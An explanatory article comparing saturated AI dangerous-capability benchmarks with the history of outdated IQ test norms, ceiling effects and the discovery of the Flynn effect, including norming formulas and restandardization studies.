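# Saturated AI benchmarks and the history of out-of-date intelligence test norms

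## What are test norms, ceilings and saturated benchmarks?

An intelligence test is a set of questions and short tasks that psychologists use to work out an intelligence quotient, or IQ. A person's IQ depends on how many questions they got right compared with a sample of people who answered the same questions some years earlier. During the twentieth century, these samples kept going out of date. Each generation tended to outscore the one before, a rise psychologists call the Flynn effect, so comparing people with an old sample made their IQs too high. Some people could also answer even the hardest questions, so their scores didn't show how able they were.

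Developers of artificial intelligence now have a similar difficulty. They measure their models (the trained programs behind chatbots and software agents) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Some benchmarks test for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, and the newest models get nearly everything right on several of these. A test can stop being useful for more than one reason, and whether the intelligence testers' experience helps here depends on the reason.

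### How a raw score becomes an IQ

The raw score is the number of questions a person answers correctly. It means little without norms, because 30 out of 40 could be an excellent result or a poor one, depending on how other people did. The National Academies' *Glossary* defines norms as statistics that summarize how one or more specified groups performed, usually groups that represent a larger population, such as all the test-takers in a country. In practice, norms are a table in which the examiner finds the raw score in the column for the person's age and reads off how the person compares with others of that age.

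The earliest intelligence scales expressed a child's performance as a "mental age". Alfred Binet in France, and Lewis Terman in the Stanford revision of Binet's scale, sorted tasks by the age at which ordinary children could manage them, and calculated mental age from the tasks a child completed. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, according to the short history in *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, and Terman's 1916 scale expressed the result as a percentage. An eight-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 125.

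The ratio works badly for adults because mental age stops rising while actual age continues to increase. Terman dealt with this by treating everyone over 16 as exactly 16. The ratio also depends on how children of each age perform, which can change. A mental age of ten is accurate only while ten-year-olds still perform at that level. Salvia, Ysseldyke and Lee (1975), in *1972 Revision of the Stanford‐Binet*, examined new norms for the American version of Binet's test and found that the average mental age at a given actual age no longer equalled that age. They concluded that testers could no longer interpret the test's mental ages as mental ages.

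David Wechsler, an American psychologist, had by then offered a replacement. His book *The measurement of adult intelligence* appeared in 1939 and presented the first intelligence scale designed specifically for adults, at a time when most tests in use with adults had no norms for anyone over 18. Wechsler dropped mental age and compared people with their own age group, a method that the encyclopedia entry *Wechsler, David* calls the deviation quotient. Nearly all modern IQs are of this kind. In its simplest form the calculation is

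IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample mean) ÷ sample standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and a few tests have used 16 or 24 instead of 15. Someone who scores exactly at the reference sample's average has an IQ of 100 by definition, however many questions they answered correctly.

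A person's IQ score therefore depends on the sample. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the sample for the fifth edition of Wechsler's adult scale, the WAIS-5. The publisher tested 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024, with 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above it. The mix of sex, ethnicity, education and region closely followed the 2022 census figures. Scoring has more steps than the formula above, since the overall IQ combines seven subtests, including vocabulary and copying patterns with blocks. But it still compares a 30-year-old with the people in this sample, chiefly those nearest in age.

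### Old norms and missing questions

On an invented test of 40 questions, the original reference sample averaged 25 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5. A woman who gets 30 right is one standard deviation above the mean, so her IQ is 115 and she has outscored roughly 84 per cent of the sample. Years later the publisher tests a new sample, which psychologists call restandardization, and finds that the average has risen to 28 while the standard deviation is still 5. Her 30 correct answers are now only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the same performance gives her an IQ of 106 and outscores about 66 per cent of the new sample.

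| Raw score (out of 40) | IQ on the old norms | IQ on the new norms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 91 |
| 30 | 115 | 106 |
| 35 | 130 | 121 |
| 40 | 145 | 136 |

The old table in this example gives everyone 9 points too many because it describes a population that no longer exists. The questions still work, since someone with 35 right scores 15 IQ points above someone with 30 on either table. The test only needs new norms from a fresh sample. Publishers usually update an intelligence test's norms every 10 to 15 years, according to Winter and colleagues, and often introduce new questions at the same time.

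The bottom row of the table shows a different failure. Suppose two people both answer all 40 questions correctly, but one of them could have gone on to answer ten harder ones. Both get the highest possible IQ, which is 145 on the old norms and 136 on the new. They have hit the test's ceiling, the highest level it can measure. The test needs harder questions to distinguish them, because new norms can't supply information that was never collected.

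People confuse outdated norms with ceilings because they tend to appear together when a population has improved, and because both make a test seem too easy. A practical way to tell them apart is to check whether the test still ranks people correctly. A test with outdated norms mislabels people but keeps them in the right order, while a test can't rank the people who have reached its ceiling.

A test's conversion table can give the same score to people whose raw scores differ. This is easiest to see at the low end of the scale. In *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, 82.6 per cent of the subtest scores of people with IQs in the 40s were a 1, the lowest score the table gives. The researchers rescored these people by their actual distance from the population average. The new scores spread out better and correlated more strongly with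 separate measures of vocabulary, non-verbal reasoning and everyday functioning, so much of the apparent limit lay in the table. Rescoring works only where raw scores differ, so it cannot distinguish between two people who both answered every question correctly.

### Comparing with others, or with a standard

An IQ is a norm-referenced score, which shows how someone compares with other test-takers. A criterion-referenced score measures what someone can do, regardless of how others perform. James Popham, an education professor, explains the difference with a spelling test in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014). A school teaches 250 difficult words and tests pupils on a representative sample of them. "This pupil can spell 90 per cent of the words" is a criterion-referenced reading of the result. A norm-referenced reading of the same result could put the pupil at the 30th, 78th or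 98th percentile, depending on how the comparison group did.

Robert Glaser, the psychologist who introduced the idea to a wide readership in 1963, had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War. The military had more applicants than places, so it needed to rank them. Glaser later worked on programmed instruction, in which pupils master a subject in small steps and the designers revise the material until practically everyone learns it. Once nearly every pupil scored close to full marks, ranking them by score was pointless, so Glaser proposed comparing each score with the skill itself rather than with other pupils' scores.

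Criterion-referenced scoring began as a response to a ceiling. With this scoring, crowding at the top is harmless if the purpose is to find out whether pupils have learned the 250 words, since full marks for the whole class show that they have. The crowding still makes it impossible to tell who the best speller is.

Popham adds two cautions. The first is that the labels describe how people interpret the results, not the test itself. A school can draw up percentile tables for a test meant to check mastery, and then read its results either way. The second concerns the word "criterion". *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* quotes Glaser's definition, measures that "depend on an absolute standard of quality", and notes that the field never settled on an unambiguous one. Some took the criterion to be a level that a person must reach. Popham, like most specialists by the end of the 1970s,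 took it to be the body of skill that the test samples. A safety decision requires both a well-described skill and a point on the scale where the decision changes. Testers call that point a cut score. Ohio University's glossary explains that people interpret or act on scores at or above it differently from scores below it.

A danger threshold for AI has to be criterion-referenced, meaning that it is set at a fixed level of ability rather than relative to other models. Suppose the worry is that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Knowing that the model ranks third among twenty current models doesn't help, because all twenty might be capable of it, or none. Intelligence testers want norms to follow the population, but regularly updating the norms for a dangerous ability would be misleading. If testers reset the average model's score to 100 every year, a model that stayed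 average would keep scoring 100 even as its abilities grew past any danger threshold.

### What saturation means for a benchmark

Most benchmarks report something close to a raw score, the percentage of tasks done correctly. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological measurement to language models, compares how benchmarks and psychological tests are built. Test developers in psychology define the ability first, try out each question on many people and discard questions that don't distinguish more able people from less able ones. Benchmark developers usually gather a very large number of questions, attach the right answers and average the results. This is quick and inexpensive, and it lets a developer evaluate a single model without a sample of other test-takers. But it means that nobody checks, question by question, how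 much room the benchmark leaves for higher scores.

When the room runs out, the benchmark is saturated: the best models score near its ceiling and their results no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this loose notion into a measurement. They take the best score and the fifth-best score on a benchmark and ask whether the gap is larger than chance would produce:

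R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1. When the gap is much smaller than the noise, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. For example, the best model might score 95 per cent on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best 93. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark as having only the square root of its actual number of questions, here 20, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. The standard error of the gap is then about 7.5 percentage points, R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which they label "very high" saturation.

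That square root has a large effect on the index. If all 400 questions are counted instead, as in an ordinary significance test, the index for the same results drops to 0.24, or "low". In the paper's own check, fewer than one benchmark in five kept its label after this change, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly moved. The index therefore seems dependable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but less so for labeling a single benchmark.

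Two neighbouring conditions are easy to mistake for saturation. One is what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, where models bunch together far below the ceiling. Five models at about 40 per cent would also get an index near 1, but a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The other is reaching the human level. Models can pass the average person and still differ clearly from one another, in which case the benchmark still works. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation need not be bad news. If the benchmark was a valid test of some task, its saturation means that models can now do the task, as with Glaser's class of good spellers.

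### Dangerous-capability tests and rule-out

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biology, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Some developers have committed to running such tests. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, which included dangerous-capability tests that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required.

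These tests measure what a model could do, which differs from what it will do when a stranger asks. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such evaluations, separates a model's hazardous knowledge from its readiness to refuse and from the severity of what it produces. A model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it, so a low score caused by refusals does not measure its ability. Developers therefore sometimes test a "helpful-only" variant, a version without the usual training to refuse.

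Evaluators have mainly used these tests for rule-out, taking a low score as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. They choose a task that anyone capable of the harm could manage, so a model that fails it after a fair attempt is not capable of the harm. A model may pass this easier task and still fall well short of what the harm requires, so a high score means only that the test can't rule the capability out.

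How much saturation matters depends on how the test's ceiling compares with the ability needed for the harmful act. If the hardest questions demand as much as the act would, a near-perfect score is alarming but easy to interpret. More often the test is easier than the act, partly because no responsible tester would have a model carry out a real attack. The developer then learns that the model can answer the hardest questions, but not how far its ability exceeds them.

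Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 are an example of saturation. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum commentary on the model's system card, describes a task scored by the speed-up a model achieved. The threshold was a 100-fold speed-up, and according to the card, a 300-fold speed-up corresponded to about 40 hours of expert work. The model reached 427-fold with one experimental set-up. The task could then no longer be used to rule out that the model could do a researcher's job, although the result did not prove that it could. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, and the company instead based its judgment primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

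Even a score in the danger range does not always settle whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on automated influence campaigns, and the helpful-only variant scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation.

### Whom should a model be compared with?

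A percentage on a benchmark has no norms behind it, so readers cannot tell from the score alone whether 70 per cent is good. The usual solution is a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. This provides much less information than the norms of an intelligence test, because a single average for "humans" or "experts" gives no spread or age bands, and often comes with no clear account of who the people were. Akhtar and colleagues left human baselines out of their definition of saturation because good ones are often impossible to obtain and existing ones come from inconsistent measurements.

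Another way to get a comparison is to give models tests that already have human norms. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI compared the model's results on university entrance and professional exams with the distribution of human scores. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object that such tests are calibrated on a particular human population, to which a model does not belong. One of their examples is a common personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, on which human averages for the various traits run from 2.89 to 3.66. Because half of the questions are worded in reverse, a model that answers "strongly agree" to everything scores exactly 3, which would be a fairly ordinary score for a person.

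It is harder to distort scores on tests of ability in this way, because agreeing with an equation doesn't solve it. The objection still applies to any claim that a model "has an IQ of 130", since the model may use different abilities from people to answer the same questions. It matters much less for a criterion-referenced claim. For example, if a model can write a program that breaks into a real computer network, the danger is the same whether or not it wrote it the way a human expert would.

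Comparing models with other models, as test norms compare people with people, requires a reference population. Ye and colleagues find norming to be one of the least developed parts of the field, and the basic obstacle they identify is that nobody has defined the right population. Researchers report raw scores without context, borrow human norms, or compare whichever few models are available. The publisher of an intelligence test can use a census to work out what a representative sample of Americans looks like, but there is no equivalent for models. The set of models changes every few months, and developers decide what goes into it. It is also unclear what counts as one test-taker, because the same model can give quite different results under different instructions, and researchers have not agreed on standard testing conditions.

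The gap matters less for danger thresholds than it first appears, because a threshold requires a standard but not a ranking. However, developers still define that standard by comparison with people. The speed-up task used 40 hours of an expert's time as its reference point, and Anthropic in effect asked 16 staff members whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. These comparisons provide fixed standards only if someone has measured what experts and entry-level researchers can do.

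## How did intelligence testers discover that their norms were out of date?

The publishers of intelligence tests measured their reference samples and printed the results in detail, but they seldom compared one sample with the next. Several researchers noticed rising scores from the 1930s onwards. Each rise had a plausible local explanation, however, and nobody put the findings together until the 1980s.

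### Early reports of rising scores

In 1936 Rundquist compared the intelligence test scores of high school seniors in 1929 and 1933. Lynn (2013), in *Who discovered the Flynn Effect?*, treats this as the first report of rising scores and lists four more from the next six years. By Lynn's account, these early studies had already found the main features of the rise: scores increased even among children too young for school, the gain did not grow during the school years, and it was larger on non-verbal tests than on verbal ones. Later textbooks left out all five authors, and Lynn argues that the effect should be named after Rundquist rather than Flynn.

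The Stanford-Binet, Terman's American version of Binet's test, gave testers an early chance to see the same thing. By the mid-1930s it was in heavy use. Time magazine reported that examiners had given it to some 250,000 people in a single year, most of them presumably schoolchildren. All of them were scored against norms from 1916. Terman and his former student Maud Merrill published the first revision in 1937. The Science Museum Group, which holds a set of the materials, says they aimed to make the test more reliable and better standardized. A reviewer of *Measuring Intelligence*, the book that introduced the revision, noted that the new version followed ten years of research and data collection and used a much larger and more representative sample.

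Merrill published figures from this restandardization in 1938. The meta-analysis *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) uses them as its earliest evidence of rising scores, covering the years 1909 to 1932. According to Pietschnig and Voracek, researchers at the time mostly attributed such rises to statistical artefacts or sampling error. That was a reasonable guess, because the new sample was much better than the old one, and with only two samples nobody could tell whether the population had changed or the 1916 sample had represented American children poorly.

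The next large comparison came in 1948, when Read Tuddenham compared the test scores of US soldiers from the two world wars. Army psychologists had tested more than a million recruits during the First World War, and the soldiers of the Second did substantially better. *Vidya*, the journal of a society for people with very high IQs, lists the three causes Tuddenham proposed: familiarity with tests, public health and nutrition, and education. Neisser (1997), in *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests*, writes that this explanation seemed plausible at the time, since the draftees of the 1940s had spent longer at school and had grown up in a country where mental tests were common. But it explained only one rise between two generations, and by the time Neisser was writing, scores had risen by about 15 more points over another half-century.

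The political scientist James Flynn, of the University of Otago in New Zealand, later explained in much the same way why these reports had led to nothing. In *Searching for Justice*, he writes that several scholars had found gains but tended to attribute them to a particular group, nation or kind of test. Schaie and Strother were an exception. In 1968, they interpreted changes in scores as differences between generations, and Pietschnig and Voracek call them the first to do so.

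### Old norms on the Stanford-Binet and the Wechsler scales

Terman and Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet again in 1960. They merged the best questions from the two parallel forms of the 1937 test into one, Form L-M, but did not test a new reference sample. Examiners in the 1960s were therefore still comparing children with those of the early 1930s. The publisher kept Form L-M but did not issue new norms for it until 1972. Anyone could then score one child's answers against both sets of norms and see how much the norms had changed in forty years.

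Holroyd and Bickley (1976), in *Comparison of the 1960 and 1972 revisions of the Stanford Binet LM*, compared the old and new norms age by age. From ages two to five, a child's IQ was about 10 points higher on the old norms than on the new. The difference shrank to between 1 and 3 points from ages eight to twelve, then grew from thirteen onwards, reaching 9 points at eighteen. They repeated the analysis for IQs of 80, 100 and 120 and got similar results, except that among teenagers the difference was larger at higher IQs.

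This pattern would be strange if the whole population had been improving steadily. At 3 points a decade, the rate Flynn later found for Americans, forty years should have added about 12 points at every age. Either preschoolers and older teenagers had improved while ten-year-olds had barely changed, or one of the two samples represented some ages better than others. Holroyd and Bickley found notable deficiencies in the 1972 procedures, although they considered the new norms a definite improvement. They preferred two rival tests, one of them Wechsler's, for assessing young children.

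Thompson (1977), in *Consequences of using the 1972 Stanford‐Binet intelligence scale norms*, scored 228 children on both the old and new norms. The new norms gave substantially lower IQs, except among the least able children. In Thompson's view, the preschoolers of 1972 were developing early and would later lose some of their lead, so a low score relative to them at age four might be a poor guide to how a child would do at age eight. The old norms matched later scores better in one group of children, but this group was limited to children whose functioning had held steady or improved, and selecting them this way favours whichever norms gave the higher starting score.

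Under the 1972 norms, an average child's mental age also no longer matched the child's actual age. An examiner using the Stanford-Binet first converted the child's successes into a mental age, then looked up the IQ for that mental age at the child's actual age. The publisher updated only the second step, a decision that Thompson thought worth reconsidering, so mental ages still described children of the 1930s. Suppose an average four-year-old of 1972 would have had an IQ of 110 on the old norms. By the old ratio formula, that child's mental age was about four years and five months, but the new tables converted it to an IQ of 100 because it had become the normal result for a four-year-old. For this reason, Salvia and colleagues included the words "a farewell to the mental age" in their title and supplied a replacement table of "test ages" based on the 1972 norms.

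Wechsler's tests also went about 25 years on one set of norms. The WISC, his scale for children, came out in 1949 with norms from 1947 and 1948, and its successor, the WISC-R, used a sample tested in 1972. The WAIS, his scale for adults, relied on a 1953 sample until the publisher tested another in 1978. Winter and colleagues remark that test publishers can no longer wait that long, because since the 1990s the psychologists who use the tests have known about the Flynn effect and demanded newer norms.

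### How Flynn compared old tests with new ones

Flynn came to the subject by accident in 1981, while analysing the US armed forces' mental tests, in which Black Americans had been gaining on white Americans. He wanted to know whether those tests correlated with ordinary IQ tests, so he went through the manuals for the Wechsler scales and the Stanford-Binet. The manuals didn't include those correlations, but each had a table comparing the new test with the previous version. In every table, people who had taken both tests averaged a higher IQ on the older one.

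The reasoning from there is short. A group of people takes the old test and the new one, usually within a few weeks. The examiner scores each test on its own norms. Since the people are the same, their ability is the same both times, and a gap between their two average IQs has to come from the people they are being measured against. A group that averaged 100 on the WISC-R averaged 108 on the WISC. These children were level with the reference sample of 1972 and comfortably ahead of the reference sample of 1947–48. So the 1972 sample must have been ahead of the 1947–48 sample, by about 8 points:

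gain between reference samples = average IQ on the old test − average IQ on the new test

Dividing the gap in scores by the years between the two samples gives a rate. Neisser works through the adult case, in which Wechsler's own study for the WAIS-R showed a gap of 7.5 points over 25 years. The table lists this case with the children's case and three newer comparisons from Winter and colleagues.

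| Old test and new test | Average IQ on the old test | Average IQ on the new test | Gap | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISC and WISC-R | 108 | 100 | 8 | about 3.3 |
| WAIS and WAIS-R | 111.3 | 103.8 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| WAIS-III and WAIS-IV | 102.9 | 100.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| WAIS-IV and WAIS-5 | 101.6 | 99.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| WISC-V and WAIS-5 | 100.4 | 99.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The people who take both tests do not have to be typical of the population, which makes the method cheap. The WAIS-R group was somewhat above average, but this didn't matter because the calculation uses only the difference between the group's two scores. In the comparison of the WAIS-III with the WAIS-IV, a separate group of 49 people with an average IQ in the 60s showed a gap of 3.1 points, close to the main group's 2.9. The method does assume that the gap is similar across ability levels, or at least that it isn't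 unusual at the level of the group tested.

Practice can distort the result, because people do better on a test after taking a similar one. Neisser puts the usual gain for children who repeat a test at 5 or 6 points. If everyone took the old test second, practice alone could produce a gap as big as fifteen or twenty years of real gains. Researchers therefore counterbalance the order. Half the group takes the old test first, half takes the new one first, and averaging the two results roughly cancels the practice gains.

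A poor reference sample is harder to deal with. If the people in the old sample were less able than the population they represented, the old test produced inflated scores from the day it came out, and that inflation will look like a rise in a later comparison. Flynn thought this had happened with the WAIS-III. In a later paper covering 14 pairings of Wechsler and Binet tests, he estimated that the WAIS-III had inflated IQs by 1.65 points even when its norms were new, and recommended setting its scores aside. If he was right, part of the 2.9-point gap between the WAIS-III and the WAIS-IV does not reflect Americans getting better at the test.

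Flynn first sent the evidence from the manuals to the *Harvard Educational Review*. Its editor and reviewer found the evidence fragmentary and unconvincing, so he set out to find every study in which the same people had taken two or more Wechsler or Stanford-Binet tests. *Psychological Bulletin* published the results in 1984 as *The Mean IQ of Americans*, and Flynn added to them a few years later. He had 73 studies with about 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. Between 1932 and 1978, white Americans had gained about 14 IQ points, or 0.30 points a year. The figure is for white Americans because the reference samples of the 1930s and 1940s included no one else.

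Merrill's figures had been dismissed because one bad sample could explain one gap, but Flynn's collection was large enough to answer that objection. A bad sample distorts neighbouring comparisons in opposite directions. If the WISC sample of 1947–48 had been unusually weak, for example, comparing the WISC with its successor would have exaggerated the gain, while comparing it with the Stanford-Binet sample of 1932 would have understated the gain or even shown a loss. Flynn instead found a rate of gain that was roughly uniform over time and similar at all ages. Bad sampling could explain this only if publishers had unintentionally drawn slightly abler samples each time for nearly fifty years, on different tests.

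### Why nobody had seen the trend

The tables Flynn used had been in print for years, in manuals that thousands of psychologists owned. They attracted so little attention partly because of how IQs are defined. Lancaster University's *Flynn effect* gives the standard explanation that each generation's average is set at 100, so the scores do not show the trend from one generation to the next.

In 1948 the average American child had an IQ of 100 on the WISC, the children's scale. By 1972 the average on the same norms had risen to about 108. Few people were in a position to notice, because an examiner tests one child at a time and cannot tell that the norms come from a lower-scoring group than current children. The publisher then tested a new sample and reset the average to 100. This corrected the norms but hid the gain, because anyone who looked only at the average on the current norms would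 have found 100 in both 1948 and 1972. The rise of about 8 points was recorded only in the manual's comparison table.

Publishers had printed that table to show that the new test measured the same thing as the old one, and their evidence was the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation depends on whether the same people score high and low on both tests, so it doesn't change if everyone scores 8 points lower on the new one. The WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5, for example, have a very high correlation of 0.92, which would be the same whether the gap between them was 2 points or 20. A reader who looked only at the correlation therefore couldn't tell whether the old norms were out of date.

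When new norms replaced old ones, an individual child's IQ could seem to decline suddenly. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* uses special education records from nine American school districts. It reports a substantial drop in IQ among children who switched from the WISC to the WISC-R, or from the WISC-R to the WISC-III. Children who took the WISC-R both times gained very slightly. Scores thus rose slowly as a set of norms aged, then fell sharply when new norms were introduced. A teacher or parent who saw only the fall might well have blamed the child's schooling.

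Raw scores are not reset this way. If publishers had given the same questions to each new sample and reported the average number of correct answers, the rise would have been visible without any special study. But they usually changed some of the questions when they updated the norms, so a raw score on the WISC cannot be compared directly with a raw score on the WISC-R.

### The survey of 14 nations

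Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist and a leading defender of the idea of general intelligence, wrote to Flynn with four reservations about the American evidence. Small samples could be biased, so Jensen wanted comprehensive ones, such as those from the mass testing of young men registered for military service. He wanted each generation to take the same test, with the trend measured in raw scores. He wanted the people tested to be old enough to have reached their peak, because children might be maturing earlier but ending up no more able than their parents. Finally, he wanted to see the trend on tests that depend as little as possible on what schools teach, though he expected that it would not appear there. His preferred example of such a test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes an abstract pattern.

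Jensen's objections were good, and Flynn designed his next study around them. He asked for data from every country that had military mental testing or a testing organization. Conscription records met most of Jensen's conditions, since nearly every young man in the country took the same test at about the same age, year after year. They also avoided the problem that had hidden the American trend, because researchers could see a rise directly in the number of questions answered correctly, without comparing two sets of norms.

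The first big result came in November 1984, when a Dutch researcher sent Flynn figures for conscripts in the Netherlands. They showed that Dutch men had made enormous gains in a single generation, and in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* Flynn calls the result "a bombshell in my letterbox". The full survey, *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations*, followed in 1987, and Flynn later extended it to 20 countries. Belgium and Israel had gains on matrices tests comparable with the Dutch ones, of 18 to 20 points in a generation. Norway kept pace until 1968 and then slowed to 7.5 points a generation. Flynn and Jensen had both expected tests like Raven's to show little or no gain, and Flynn writes that it "staggered both of us" when those tests showed the largest gains of all.

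The national data sets varied widely in quality. Some countries had scores on an unchanged test for nearly complete generations of young men, while others had only small or unrepresentative samples. Flynn therefore sorted the evidence into four grades, from verified to speculative, instead of averaging it all. Even without the weaker grades, several countries still showed very large gains. A doubtful result from one country became somewhat more believable when it agreed with a solid result from another, but it was not sufficient evidence on its own.

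Even with a good sample, marking could distort the trend. On a test with spoken answers, the examiner often has to decide whether a reply deserves full or partial credit, and an examiner who has heard that the norms are too easy may unintentionally mark more strictly. This would lower the later scores and make the gain look smaller than it was. Matrices tests are less prone to this problem because the test-taker chooses from a fixed set of answers, so the examiner doesn't have to judge how much credit a reply deserves.

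The name "Flynn effect" came later, from Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994). Flynn believed he was given the honour because he had inferred a persistent and perhaps universal phenomenon where others had seen isolated cases, which he called "more a product of accident than perspicacity". Lynn's complaint about priority is fair as far as the first observation goes. Williams (2013), in *Overview of the Flynn effect*, also notes that various researchers found gains after the Second World War, well before the reports of the 1980s. Those researchers did not have enough comparisons to show that the problem affected norms in general.

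### How quickly do norms go out of date?

Psychologists began to use Flynn's figure of 0.30 points a year as a rule of thumb for correcting IQs from old tests. Two meta-analyses have since tested the figure by pooling the results of many earlier studies.

In *The Flynn Effect: A Meta-Analysis* (2014), Trahan and colleagues pooled 285 studies in which people had taken two tests with different norms, the same kind of evidence that Flynn had used in 1984. The average gain was 2.31 points a decade, and Winter and colleagues note that it was consistent across ages and levels of ability. For Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests from 1972 onwards, the estimate was 2.93 points, very close to Flynn's, with no sign that the effect was fading.

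A year later, Pietschnig and Voracek gathered a broader set of 219 studies, covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. They found an average gain of 0.28 points a year on full IQ tests, or about 29 points (nearly two standard deviations) over the whole period. Individual studies ranged from a loss of 0.76 points a year to a gain of 1.98, although about 90 per cent of the changes on full tests were upwards. Gains were about 0.72 points a year between the world wars and 0.21 during the Second World War. They recovered after the 1940s, held steady until the 1970s and then slowed.

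How far norms are out of date also depends on what the test measures. Pietschnig and Voracek separate fluid tests, which require reasoning but almost no prior knowledge, from crystallized tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary. Fluid scores rose by 0.41 points a year and crystallized scores by 0.21, so 15-year-old norms would overstate scores by about 6 points on a reasoning test and about 3 on a vocabulary test. In the most recent part of their data, the annual gains were only 0.22 for fluid tests (from 1985) and 0.04 for crystallized tests (from 1987). At those rates, norms of the same age would overstate scores by roughly 3 points on a reasoning test and by less than 1 on a test of knowledge.

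The two meta-analyses disagree about the slowdown, but they cover different populations. Pietschnig and Voracek pooled results from around the world, including several European countries where the rise had stopped or reversed, while the steady rate of nearly 3 points in Trahan's study comes from tests used mainly with Americans. Until recently, one could argue that gains were fading in Europe but continuing in the United States.

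The newest American evidence comes from the WAIS-5, published in 2024. Winter and colleagues calculated the current rate from two counterbalanced studies described in its manual. In one, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5, on average four weeks apart. The WAIS-IV norms date from 2007–2008, so at the old rate the gap would have been nearly 5 points. It was 1.9 points, or 1.2 points a decade. In the other study, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the WAIS-5 and the WISC-V, the current children's scale, whose norms date from about 2013. The gap was 1.2 points, which is also 1.2 points a decade.

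Winter and colleagues list the small samples as a limitation, but sample size is probably not the main problem. When two tests correlate at 0.92, most people's scores differ only modestly between them, and the average difference across 186 people is fairly precise. A rough calculation puts the margin of error at a little under 1 IQ point, so the true gap should be between about 1 and 3 points, well short of 5.

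The more serious doubt is whether the two tests measure the same mix of abilities. Overall IQ was based on ten subtests in the WAIS-IV and is based on seven in the WAIS-5. The share of working memory and processing speed tasks in the total fell from 40 per cent to less than 29 per cent, and the publisher dropped the arithmetic subtest altogether. Scores have risen at different rates on different subtests, so a test that gave more weight to abilities that had stopped rising would show a smaller gap even if the population had changed at the same rate as before. Winter and colleagues accept that this could explain at least part of the apparent decline.

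They also take the agreement between the two studies as some confirmation, but it confirms less than it seems to because both studies use the same WAIS-5 norms. If the people tested in 2023 were slightly less able than the population they represent, the new IQs would be slightly too high and both gaps would shrink. The pandemic also fell between the old samples and the new one, and nobody knows how it affected scores.

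Other recent American studies also suggest that scores have not risen by a steady 3 points a decade. In *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (2023), Dworak, Revelle and Condon used thirteen years of online test results from 394,378 adults and found that overall scores had fallen. These volunteers were not a representative sample, and the mix of people taking the test may have changed over the years. Platt and colleagues (2019), whose results Winter and colleagues summarize, compared more than 10,000 American adolescents on a reasoning test. Scores rose by 2.3 points a decade among thirteen-year-olds and fell by about 1.7 among eighteen-year-olds. They rose by 3.5 points among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. If these figures are right, subtracting 3 points a decade from everyone's score would be roughly correct for the teenagers with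 the highest IQs, but it would lower the scores of those with the lowest IQs when they should be raised.

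## How did testers measure people who reached the top of the scale?

A test can show that able people have improved only if it leaves them room to score higher. The Dutch army's test, whose results reached Flynn in 1984, gradually lost that room. From 1945 onwards, the army gave its conscripts the same 40 questions from Raven's Progressive Matrices. The share of men who got more than 24 right rose from 31.2 per cent in 1952 to 82.2 per cent in 1981/82. The scores no longer formed a symmetrical bell curve, because the ablest men were crowded together near 40.

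### How a ceiling distorts a measured gain

To express a gain in IQ points, researchers usually divide the rise in the mean raw score by the standard deviation and multiply by 15. A ceiling affects both numbers. Suppose five people would get 20, 26, 30, 38 and 46 questions right on a test with no ceiling. On a 40-question test, the top scorer can get only 40, so the mean falls from 32 to 30.8 and the standard deviation from 9.1 to 7.4. The lower mean makes a gain look too small, while the lower standard deviation makes it look too large because each extra correct answer converts into more IQ points. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. The median, the score of the person in the middle, is 30 on both tests, and it stays accurate as long as fewer than half the people reach the ceiling.

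In his survey of 14 nations, Flynn therefore used only figures that the ceiling had barely touched. He compared the later median, 29.50, with the mean for 1954, 21.39, when few men came near full marks. For the spread he used the 1954 standard deviation, 6.738:

gain = 15 × (29.50 − 21.39) ÷ 6.738 ≈ 18 IQ points

If the ceiling had shrunk the later standard deviation to 5, for example, and Flynn had divided by that, he would have calculated the same improvement as 24 points.

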